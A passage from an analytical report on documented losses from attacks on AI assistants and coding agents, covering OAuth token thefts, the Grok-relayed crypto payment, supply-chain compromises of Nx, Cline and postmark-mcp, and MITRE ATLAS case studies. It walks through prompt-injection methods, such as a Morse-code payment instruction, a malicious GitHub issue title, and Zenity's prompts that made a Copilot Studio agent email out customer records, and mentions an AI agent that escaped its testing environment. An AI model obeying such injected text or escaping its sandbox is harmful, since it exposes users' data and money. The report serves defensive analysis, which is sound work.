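The response to the theft disrupted work even at companies that had lost no data. Salesloft took its Drift chatbot offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed it from customers' websites. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found only limited reconnaissance there. While the connection was down, sales staff could not import Salesforce records, and the product's deal and forecasting pages did not work properly.

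According to Dissent, the attackers behind the wider campaign against Salesforce customers threatened to publish stolen data unless victims paid a ransom. Neither Cloudflare nor Google reports a payment connected with Drift. Victims may well have paid, but the documented losses are disclosed records and interrupted work.

The next theft of this kind came in November 2025 through Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep track of their customers. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight had been a victim of the earlier Drift theft. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) quotes Denis Calderone, who compared the sequence to a Russian nesting doll because Salesloft's breach exposed Gainsight and Gainsight's breach exposed its customers.

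That sequence is plausible, because the Drift intruder was looking for credentials that would open other systems. But the order of events does not prove that anyone used a secret from the first theft to carry out the second. Gainsight's product was a customer-management platform, so its breach shows that a thief can get the same records through a connected product that isn't an AI assistant.

### Context.ai and Vercel

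The 2026 breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, involved an AI product that Vercel had never bought. An employee had used a Vercel work account to sign up for AI Office Suite, a consumer product from Context.ai. The suite's agents made documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee appears to have granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's Google settings appear to have allowed this.

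Trend Micro traces the attack to about February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud environment, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which the shutdown would not have cancelled.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs, which often include database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel encrypts these variables, but its systems could decrypt those that customers had not marked as sensitive.

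As with Drift, the attacker stole the product's access rather than manipulating its model. Vercel's disclosures indicate that the attacker obtained confidential configuration data for a "limited subset" of customers and a small number of further accounts that Vercel found later. The data was valuable mainly for its credentials, and Vercel does not describe anyone using them to take something else. According to RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*, the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and allegedly offered the data for $2 million. That asking price on a criminal forum is poor evidence of what the victims lost.

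Vercel notified the customers and told them to replace the exposed credentials, warning that deleting a project or account would not make a stolen key harmless. It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026. It believes the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations, so there may be more victims elsewhere than among Vercel's customers.

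### Klue and other thefts in 2026

Klue sells companies an AI platform that gathers information about competitors for their sales staff. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), citing the security firm Huntress, reports that in June 2026 an intruder entered Klue's systems with an old, unused test credential that was still active. The intruder added malicious code that collected customers' OAuth tokens.

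According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* for the US brokerage firms it regulates, the thieves used automated scripts to copy customer-relationship records in bulk from Salesforce, including business contacts and support cases, and then tried to extort the victims. Klue's tokens could also open connections to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack. Salesforce disabled the Klue connection on 17 June, five days after Klue detected the breach.

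Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, compared the breach to those involving Drift and Gainsight, and the resemblance is close. The attackers again did not need to manipulate a model. The publication reports that Klue had 500 customers, but that is its total number of customers, not the number that lost data.

In November 2026, researchers found that attackers had spent months stealing customers' prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such hosts, dropped all three, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026). If a business assistant includes company records in its requests, a thief at the host can read those records without an access token for the company's own systems.

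Other breaches that autumn exposed AI credentials but did not involve using an assistant to attack its owner. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes hackers stealing access tokens for AI models so that they could run the models at somebody else's expense. The victim may have to pay the bill, but the thief does not necessarily get any of the victim's records. A breach at the coding tool OpenCode may also have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4 per cent of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

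Arghire's headline names WorkOS, whose *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment. Because the agent was the intruder, the incident doesn't belong among compromises of a victim's assistant.

### The payment that Grok relayed

One theft did depend on what a model wrote. In May 2026 somebody used Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, to make a payment agent called Bankrbot send away cryptocurrency. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs four steps:

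1. A wallet linked to Grok's account on X held a digital membership pass that gave it wider powers to make transfers through Bankrbot.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok translated the message and posted the result publicly, with Bankrbot's name in it.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a valid instruction and transferred 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker.

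CryptoSlate valued the transfer at $155,000 to $200,000. Public transaction records confirm the payment, but the attacker's original post is no longer available, so the account of the Morse code relies on other people's posts. A statement by Bankr's developer supports the general account of how the attack reached the agent. An earlier version of the agent had ignored all replies from Grok to stop one model from passing malicious instructions to another. The developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent.

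The sources differ on the first step. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found the membership pass already in the wallet, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker reportedly sent it there. The second version is more worrying for designers of payment agents because it would mean that an outsider could expand what the wallet can do by sending it a pass.

In this case, the attacker manipulated the system through its models and stole no password or token. Grok's error was small, since translating Morse code is a normal chatbot task. The serious error was in Bankrbot, the confused deputy, which had the power to pay and let text from a public post authorise a payment.

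OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the event as realized harm to property, but its summary is AI-generated, so it adds little independent evidence. The final loss was smaller than most headlines reported. Bankr's developer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. If the attacker kept the rest, the loss was about $31,000 to $40,000 at that day's prices.

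It isn't clear who bore that loss. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. No company had put its operating funds there. The transfer is good evidence that this kind of attack can move real money, but a poor basis for estimating how much an ordinary business would lose.

Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, and owners can also turn off payments triggered by replies on X. Others are trying similar attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. These sites are evidence of attempts, but no losses from them have been documented.

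### Why the method changes the hazard

An EchoLeak email and a stolen Drift token could both disclose the same customer's correspondence. The customer would be no better off in one case than in the other. For the company that has to prevent the loss, however, the two attacks start from different hazards:

| | Manipulating the model | Stealing its access |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Text that reaches the model and gets past its safeguards | A copy of a valid token or password |
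| What the attacker can reach | Whatever the model has in front of it or can do with its tools during the task | Everything that the token permits |
| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation or task | Until the token expires or someone cancels it |
| What one success yields | Usually data or money from one user or account | Possibly the tokens of every customer the vendor serves |
| What reduces the hazard | Keeping outside text away from private data; approval of important actions | Fewer and narrower connections; short-lived tokens; limits on where a token works |

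In the first column, the risk arises when a model reads an outsider's text while it has access to something valuable. In the second, the risk is the standing access itself, which remains even if the company's staff have stopped using the product. A model that never followed outsiders' instructions would have prevented the Grok-relayed payment but would not have protected the customers of Drift, Context.ai or Klue.

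Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, and concluded that this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its Secureworks business had removed Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Both had used the same vendor as Cloudflare, but Drift had no standing access to their Salesforce records, so the intruder had no Drift token with which to open them.

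Some assistants need to be connected to a company's other systems to do their job. A website chatbot that passes enquiries to staff may need to create a support case, and a sales assistant is of little use if it cannot see any customer records. But it is hard to see why a chatbot on Cloudflare's website would need to export the text of every support case. Cloudflare now recommends giving each outside application the minimum access it needs and restricting the internet addresses from which it can connect. Restricting addresses would have made a copied token much less useful, because Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses.

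Suppose Dunmore Pumps, the invented manufacturer, adds a chatbot to its website and connects it to its service records. If the chatbot's token only allows it to add new enquiries, a thief who steals the token can fill the system with nonsense but cannot read the existing records. If the token can read everything, the thief can copy the service history of every water company that Dunmore supplies. Testing the chatbot with malicious prompts would not show how much a stolen token exposes, so someone has to check the token's permissions.

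The Drift theft is the largest loss in this group, but there is a fair objection to calling it an AI incident, because an ordinary calendar tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes an event only if the agent itself did the damage, or did what the attacker wanted, by using one of its tools. That rule includes the Grok-relayed payment but excludes the Drift theft, which suits a paper testing how models behave. A company deciding whether to install an assistant has reason to count the Drift theft too, because it would take on the assistant's connections along with its model.

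Most of the documented cases here involve stolen access, perhaps partly because it is easier to notice than manipulation of an assistant. Cloudflare could date the theft of its records to the second from Salesforce's logs, and extortionists contact their victims. Manipulation, as with EchoLeak, may leave no sign that the victim would notice. The cases are good evidence that attackers exploit standing access on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they rarely manipulate the model.

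## Attacks through coding agents and their add-ons that caused losses

Coding agents and their add-ons run on customers' own computers, so anyone who can publish a new version of one can run code on those computers. The thefts through Drift, Context.ai and Klue were different because each began at a vendor that held access to its customers' systems. Between July 2025 and November 2026, outsiders published new versions of several coding agents and add-ons. One attempt failed on every machine it reached, and another ended with an attacker shutting down a company's production databases.

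Headlines about these attacks often merge four quantities:

1. Downloads or installations of the affected software
2. Machines on which the attacker's code ran
3. Secrets or files that the attacker took
4. Later loss, when somebody used what the attacker had taken

Downloads are the easiest measure to count and usually give the largest figure. Suppose the build server at Dunmore Pumps, the invented manufacturer, downloads a malicious package 40 times in an afternoon with installation scripts turned off. One developer also installs it on a laptop with scripts turned on. The package copies three passwords, and Dunmore cancels them before anyone uses them. The package was downloaded 41 times, but it affected one machine and stole three passwords, with no later loss.

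### Amazon Q and the instruction that never ran

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's AI coding assistant. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had more than 964,000 installations by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). A hacker told the news site 404 Media that they proposed a change to the extension's public source code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, included the hacker's code.

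AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) instead attributes the break-in to a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions in the extension's build system. The intruder used the token to add code to the repository, and the release process included that code automatically. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent and tell it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

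A syntax error stopped the data-wiping commands injected into Amazon's AI coding agent. AWS concluded that the code had changed no service or customer environment. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reports that the hacker made the code defective on purpose, to send a message about the security of AI coding tools. Whether the defect was deliberate or a mistake, customers were lucky that the intruder introduced it.

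AWS's assurance is easier to check than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because AWS only had to show that one piece of code could not work. AWS also published a digital fingerprint of the release, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm that it is the right file and then read the code.

The event was therefore a near miss for customers. The intruder got past the repository's controls, the release process and the extension marketplace, and only a defect in the intruder's code prevented damage. AWS suffered a small loss because an outsider altered its software and it had to withdraw a release. The 964,000 installations cover every version since the extension's launch, so they are not a count of victims. AWS gave no figure for version 1.84.0.

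### Nx and the published source code

Nx is a tool for building and testing software projects. Developers install it about 6 million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx that stayed available for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for the Nx team.

An attacker proposed a change to Nx with commands in the title, and an automated job on GitHub ran them. The attacker used that job's permissions to steal the npm token Nx used to publish its releases. This break-in did not involve AI. The malicious versions lacked the signature that links a package to its maker's release process, but people could still install them from npm.

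When a developer installed one, a script copied GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other credentials. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with their approval requests turned off and told them to list files that might contain secrets. It then put what it had collected in a new public repository under the developer's GitHub account. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for exposed credentials, notes reports that the script also shut down some computers whenever the developer opened a terminal.

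The victims' AI tools contributed little to the theft, and an ordinary script would have stolen nearly everything of value. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz of data from more than 1,000 victims, found that about half had at least one of the tools. Some tools lacked credit or a valid login, some refused the task, and others searched only the folder containing Nx itself. The AI search produced stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in more than 20,000 such files, while the leak as a whole contained over 2,000 verified secrets. GitGuardian found that the tools had written the requested list on only 95 of 366 systems.

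Those rates apply to the tools of August 2025 and to an attacker who was still experimenting. The malicious releases contained three versions of the instructions, and the one that posed as authorised security testing prompted refusals. A better-prepared attacker using current agents could achieve much higher rates.

Nobody has published a count of downloads of the malicious versions. At Nx's usual rate, users would have installed it about 140,000 times in four hours, but many projects specify an older version, so the real number was probably much lower. Wiz found that more than 1,700 users had secrets published. Others may have run the script without any data leaving their machines, because the upload required GitHub's command-line tool.

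The clearest loss came two days later, on 28 August, when attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 further secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. The two companies collected their data separately, and Wiz's figure is the safer minimum.

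The Nx attack counts as a realized disclosure, whether or not anyone later misused the code, because it let strangers copy source code that organisations had kept private. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected.

GitHub took down the first public repositories but left the stolen tokens working. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after the takedown, and almost 80 per cent on the evening of 29 August. GitHub had cancelled most of them by the following evening. The attackers published the private repositories during that delay.

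Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a much larger loss at an unnamed client of Mandiant, Google's investigation business. An employee opened a code editor whose Nx plugin started an update, and a malicious script stole the employee's GitHub token. Attackers used the token to gain administrator control of the company's Amazon cloud account in less than three days. They copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and published all the company's internal repositories. Google does not give the cost.

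In a diagram of the attack, Google says an AI tool helped find the employee's keys. But Wiz's analysis indicates that the script took GitHub tokens directly, so the company would probably have lost the employee's GitHub token even if the employee had never installed an AI tool.

The stolen tokens may also have enabled a second large attack, the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread between npm projects in September 2025. Datadog Security Labs reports that the group behind the Nx attack is believed to have started the worm using tokens nobody had replaced. According to OSV (2025), a database of software vulnerabilities, a second version of the worm in November reached a package containing an MCP server for Postman, a tool for testing software interfaces.

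### postmark-mcp and the copied emails

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. Someone copied the code of its official MCP server and published it on npm under the name postmark-mcp. The first 15 releases worked as advertised. The next, version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server.

An assistant using the tool would send an email as instructed and receive confirmation that it had been sent. As in the Drift theft, nobody had manipulated the model.

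Koi, the security company that found the extra line, suggested that 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It assumed that 20 per cent of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The 1,500 figure is doubtful as a weekly average because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, and the package had already been through 15 earlier releases.

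Postmark confirmed that the package copied users' emails and that its own services were unaffected. The package very probably disclosed some real correspondence, because people were downloading the tool and the new line of code did nothing but copy email. Neither Postmark nor Koi names an organisation whose email the attacker received, counts the messages or describes anyone using them, so the size of the loss is unknown.

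A company that used postmark-mcp could find out more by searching its mail logs for the attacker's address. It would also have to remove its own copy of the tool. The developer deleted postmark-mcp from npm after Koi got in touch, but that did not affect copies already installed.

### Cline and the bug report

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to respond to bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went directly into the second agent's instructions. That agent could run commands.

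In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed how an outsider could exploit this. In tests on a copy of the project, Khan wrote a title that told the agent to install a package, and the agent did so every time. The agent could not publish Cline, but it shared stored build files with a nightly job that could. An attacker who replaced those files could run code in the nightly job and copy the release tokens.

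Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times. Cline acted only when Khan published the findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token when it replaced its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. The release stayed available for about eight hours.

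The evidence that a bug report led to the token's theft is strong but circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted report from 28 January whose title used Khan's technique. Khan's test project had been public, so the attacker could have copied the technique from it. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, and on 10 February received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold valid Cline credentials. Bargury could not recover the code the agent would have downloaded, and no published log records the token leaving the nightly job.

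The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the altered release, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. A widely shared headline, which LWN repeated in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), counted each download as a compromised machine. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is better evidence that the script ran but does not establish how many machines were involved.

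Developers who received OpenClaw this way suffered a small realized loss, because somebody changed the software on their computers without permission. None of the accounts documents theft of files or secrets from those computers. Cline rated the event as low severity, which fits what the attacker did. But the token allowed the attacker to run any code on the computer of anyone who installed the update, which fits Bargury's view that the severity could hardly be higher. Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

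### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Criminals published hundreds of skills, some of which installed programs that collected browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* also mentions keyloggers and backdoors.

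Counts of the malicious skills vary widely:

| Who counted | Result | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | 341, later 824 | An audit of 2,857 skills, updated as the marketplace grew |
| A second team, as reported in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | At least 1,184 by 5 February 2026 | Skills from twelve accounts, one of which published 677 |
| Bitdefender | About 17 per cent | Skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks |
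| *Technical Report* | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand, with republished copies counted separately |

Koi's later figure appears in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Bitdefender's appears in a report by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, and the hand-checked count appears in *Technical Report* (2026). All four figures describe what the marketplace offered, not how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything through one. Kumar and colleagues avoid one source of inflation by recording each campaign once in their registry, however many packages it used.

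The large totals also come from a few attackers repeating themselves. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that 86.3 per cent used the same trick, offering a harmless service but first requiring the user or the agent to install a fake component. Most of the sample was ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. Two skills used a method more specific to agents, rewriting the agent's description of its own identity and goals.

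Download figures for skills are especially weak evidence because attackers inflated them to raise their skills' rankings. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. The attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, much as the publisher of postmark-mcp had done. Some of the downloads may therefore have been fake or of versions that were still harmless.

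A campaign called TrojanPony provides firmer evidence of a loss, because the attacker corrupted genuine developers' software. From July 2026, the attacker published fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. The fakes installed a password stealer on Windows. On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public repositories containing the malicious files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks, meaning copies made on GitHub, and 20 were genuine developers' repositories that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token. One of the fake skills was still listed on another marketplace, skills.sh, after passing three security audits.

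Attackers can also take over a legitimate add-on. In September 2026, they stole publishing tokens and used them to hijack a MemTensor plugin that gives OpenClaw agents a lasting memory. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a program that collected cloud keys and other credentials when the agent started or recalled a memory. The article gives no number of victims.

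### What attackers took and how they reached their victims

The main cases differ most in how much anybody knows about them:

| Case | Downloads or installations | Machines on which the code ran | Secrets or files taken | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Unknown for this version | Unknown; the code failed wherever it started | None | None |
| Nx | Unknown for the malicious versions | At least those of 1,700 users | Over 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files | At least 6,700 private repositories published; one company's cloud data copied and systems destroyed |
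| postmark-mcp | About 1,643, probably including clean versions | Unknown | Unknown number of emails | None documented |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 4,000 | Unknown, but more than none | None documented | None documented |
| ClawHub skills | Unreliable | Unknown | Unknown | No total available |

Nx is the only case with figures for both the theft and what followed, partly because the attackers published the stolen data on GitHub, where Wiz and GitGuardian could examine it. If the script had sent everything to a private server, as postmark-mcp did, the public record might contain little more than the number of weekly Nx installations.

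Attackers usually take credentials and source code because developers' computers hold both. No case in the table includes a documented theft of money. Google's report describes a related theft in which North Korean hackers stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency from a company in 2025. They persuaded a developer to download a malicious project, which the developer opened in an AI-assisted code editor and eventually ran. Google does not say that the editor's AI made the decision to run the code, so the theft is weak evidence about coding agents.

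In the four cases other than ClawHub, the attacker reached victims through a new version of software they already used. Prompt wording mattered much less. The Amazon Q prompt never reached a model, the Nx prompts added few secrets to those stolen, and postmark-mcp needed no prompt. Most of the malicious ClawHub skills depended on a fake component that a person could have installed as easily as an agent.

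Cline fits this generalisation least well, because the attack apparently began with a malicious prompt that an agent followed. Without the bug-report agent, the attacker would have needed another way into the nightly job. But the prompt gave access only to a job that could not publish anything. The release token made the roughly 4,000 downloads possible, and it remained valid for eight days after Cline had removed the agent. The developers who installed the altered release could not have detected a malicious prompt, because their own agents never read one.

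The Nx attackers obtained the same kind of token without prompt injection. Both attacks began with a title that a stranger had typed into GitHub. At Nx, an ordinary script ran part of the title as a command, an error that programmers know how to prevent. At Cline, the title was a prompt injection, so sanitizing titles would not have made the agent safe. Cline had to remove the agent's ability to run commands or isolate the agent from anything the release process used.

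Both companies have since stopped using stored npm tokens. Their release systems now prove their identity to npm each time they publish, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Nx also requires a person to approve each release, which matters because an attacker who controls the release system can still publish from it. The company in Google's report used the same kind of identity check between GitHub and Amazon's cloud. The attackers got through by taking over an account that the cloud already trusted, and its permissions were broad enough to create a new administrator.

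## What the MITRE ATLAS case studies record

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes the attacks on Amazon Q and postmark-mcp in ATLAS, its knowledge base of attack techniques. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 68 case studies, 28 of which concern assistants, agents or the components they use. MITRE classes Amazon Q and postmark-mcp as incidents and the other 26 as exercises. Of the two incidents, only postmark-mcp caused its users any loss. ATLAS is a good guide to how attacks on agents work, but it contains very little about the losses they have caused.

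### How MITRE builds a case study

Each case study has a summary, a date, an actor, a target and usually some references, followed by ordered steps. For each step, MITRE describes an action and labels it with a technique, which is the method (such as sending data out through one of the agent's tools), and a tactic, which is the attacker's aim at that point (such as initial access or exfiltration). ATLAS has 16 tactics, and one technique can serve several of them.

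The labels help security teams find attacks that a single defence might stop. For example, MITRE has one label for attacks in which an assistant's displayed answer sends data out through an image or a link. At least five of the 28 studies have this label, including EchoLeak and the attack on Slack AI. A company considering blocking external images and links can use the label to see which attacks the change would have affected.

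The steps are a less reliable record of events, because the format has no field that separates what happened from what could have happened. The last step in the EchoLeak case study begins "If exploited against a real enterprise user". In a case study of exposed OpenClaw agents, the last three of the ten steps are things the researcher "could have" done. MITRE labels these hypothetical steps the same way as real ones, so a program that counted every step labelled "impact" would include harms that did not occur.

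### Incidents and exercises

Most case studies classed as exercises are tests by researchers, and most classed as incidents are the work of attackers, but the type does not show whether anyone suffered a loss. For example, one incident is Skynet, a malware prototype containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI malware detectors. The injection failed on the models that the security company Check Point tested, and the malware never sent out the files it collected.

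MITRE also classes some similar cases differently, one as an incident and another as an exercise. Researchers found that anyone could register an account and open the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The repository held credentials for live systems, and MITRE classes the discovery as an incident. Another researcher read real owners' credentials on exposed OpenClaw systems, but MITRE classes that study as an exercise. Anyone looking for effects on real people therefore has to read the exercises too.

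ATLAS lists 18 incidents in total. The two largest reported frauds involve identity checks, not agents. In one, two people collected $77 million after deceiving a Chinese tax office's facial recognition service. In the other, a man who got past ID.me's identity checks received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. A reader searching ATLAS for the cost of "AI attacks" would find these sums first, but they don't measure losses from hijacked assistants.

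### The 28 studies of assistants and agents

The count includes studies of attacks on language-model assistants or agents that could read a user's material or call tools, and on the add-ons or frameworks they used. It includes consumer products such as ChatGPT because ATLAS does not separate them from workplace products. It excludes attacks on bare models, training data and malware detectors, and cases in which criminals used their own AI. MITRE numbers the studies from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, and the table omits the "AML" prefix.

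| How the study ended | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to an outsider | 13: Bing Chat (CS0020), ChatGPT (CS0021, CS0066), a test email assistant (CS0024), Google Bard (CS0029), Slack AI (CS0035), a Copilot Studio agent (CS0037), Atlassian's tools for Jira (CS0039), the code editor Cursor (CS0045), a test MCP tool (CS0054), Microsoft 365 Copilot (CS0059), Lenovo's support chatbot (CS0060), Claude Code's GitHub Action (CS0067) | 1: postmark-mcp (CS0053) |
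| Data destroyed or altered | 3: ChatGPT's memory (CS0040), Cursor and GitHub Copilot (CS0041), Claude's computer-use agent (CS0046) | 1: Amazon Q (CS0047), where the code failed |
| Payment misdirected | 1: Microsoft 365 Copilot (CS0026), where nobody made the payment | 0 |
| Access or control only | 8: desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot (CS0036), Google Gemini (CS0038), OpenClaw (CS0048 to CS0051), Claude's computer-use agent (CS0055), Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework (CS0062) | 0 |
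| Several of these | 1: Google Gemini (CS0063) | 0 |

A looser inclusion rule would add four exercises: a maths website that ran code written by a model (CS0016), flaws in 11 development frameworks (CS0052), malware that relayed commands through public chatbots (CS0061) and poisoned model files (CS0064). The total would then be 32 studies, still including only two incidents. Skynet would be a third incident if an AI malware detector counted as an assistant, but it would not add a loss.

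The table sorts the exercises by what the researchers achieved or tried to show, so "data sent to an outsider" usually means test data. In five of those 13 exercises, the researchers took only credentials, such as an access key or a login cookie, which would have been a step towards a loss.

The only case study about payments dates from August 2024. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, sent an email containing false bank details to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the false ones and cited them as though they came from a trustworthy document. MITRE labels the last step as financial harm, but money is lost only if an employee makes the transfer. This is ordinary invoice fraud, made more convincing because the false details come from Copilot. A company that phones suppliers to confirm new bank details would probably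 catch it.

In some of the "access only" exercises, the attacker also started with more access than an outsider would normally have. In the study of desktop applications, the attacker was already on the victim's computer and copied login tokens from its memory. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the attack did not cross a security boundary that would merit a CVE number.

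The collection reflects who does this research and what MITRE chooses to add. Five finders account for half of the 26 exercises, and one of them, researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, accounts for five exercises. In September 2025 ATLAS had 33 case studies, of which 5 meet the counting rule. Since then MITRE has added 35, of which 23 meet it. That increase doesn't measure a rise in attacks, because some of the added exercises were more than a year old, including two on Gemini and ChatGPT that date from February 2024 and entered ATLAS in November 2025.

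ATLAS also omits most of the larger losses. It has no case study of the Drift token theft, the publication of private code after the Nx attack, the altered Cline release or the payment that Grok relayed. The Drift theft may fall outside ATLAS's scope, because the intruder did not attack a model. That explanation fits the Cline and Grok cases less well, because outsiders apparently used text to direct an agent in both. MITRE accepts proposed case studies from the public, so a case may be missing because nobody has written it up.

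### Zenity's copy of a customer-service agent

In June 2025 Zenity attacked a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (CS0037). Zenity had built the agent itself, modelling it on McKinsey's. The agent read incoming requests from customers, looked up their earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details. MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps:

| Steps | What happened | MITRE's tactics |
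|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Zenity looked for a support address that an agent might manage, emailed it a prompt asking for a reply to a different address, and received the reply | Reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution |
| 5–6 | Zenity inferred that incoming email started the agent and that the agent could send email | Discovery |
| 7–10 | Further prompts revealed a file of customer accounts and a tool for retrieving Salesforce records | AI model access, execution, discovery |
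| 11–14 | A final prompt made the agent retrieve the whole file and all the customer records and email them to Zenity | Resource development, collection, exfiltration |

Ten of the 14 steps come before the final prompt, and the researchers used most of them to learn what the agent could do. They needed no inside knowledge because the agent answered their questions. A defender therefore has two chances to notice the attack before the agent sends out any records. A customer-service inbox should rarely receive questions about the agent's tools, and the agent should rarely reply to an address other than the sender's.

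The attack worked because anybody could start the agent by email, and the agent could read every customer's record and send email to any address. An agent limited to the sender's own record, or to emailing the firm's consultants, could not have sent Zenity the whole customer list. MITRE reports that Microsoft fixed the problem quickly and that Zenity's prompts no longer work, but warns that other prompts might.

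No company was a victim in this case, because the agent and its set-up were Zenity's, although MITRE writes that the agent retrieved all the records from "the victim's CRM", the customer database. The study does not include a success rate or the number of prompts that failed before one worked.

Eight of the exercise's 14 steps use techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, in a release that included agent techniques developed with Zenity. Zenity also helped to supply the exercise, so the close match between its steps and the techniques is expected. The exercise illustrates those techniques but is not independent evidence that attackers use them.

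### The postmark-mcp theft in nine steps

MITRE uses the same format for the theft of emails through postmark-mcp (CS0053), with nine steps:

1. The attacker registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, which Postmark itself had not done.
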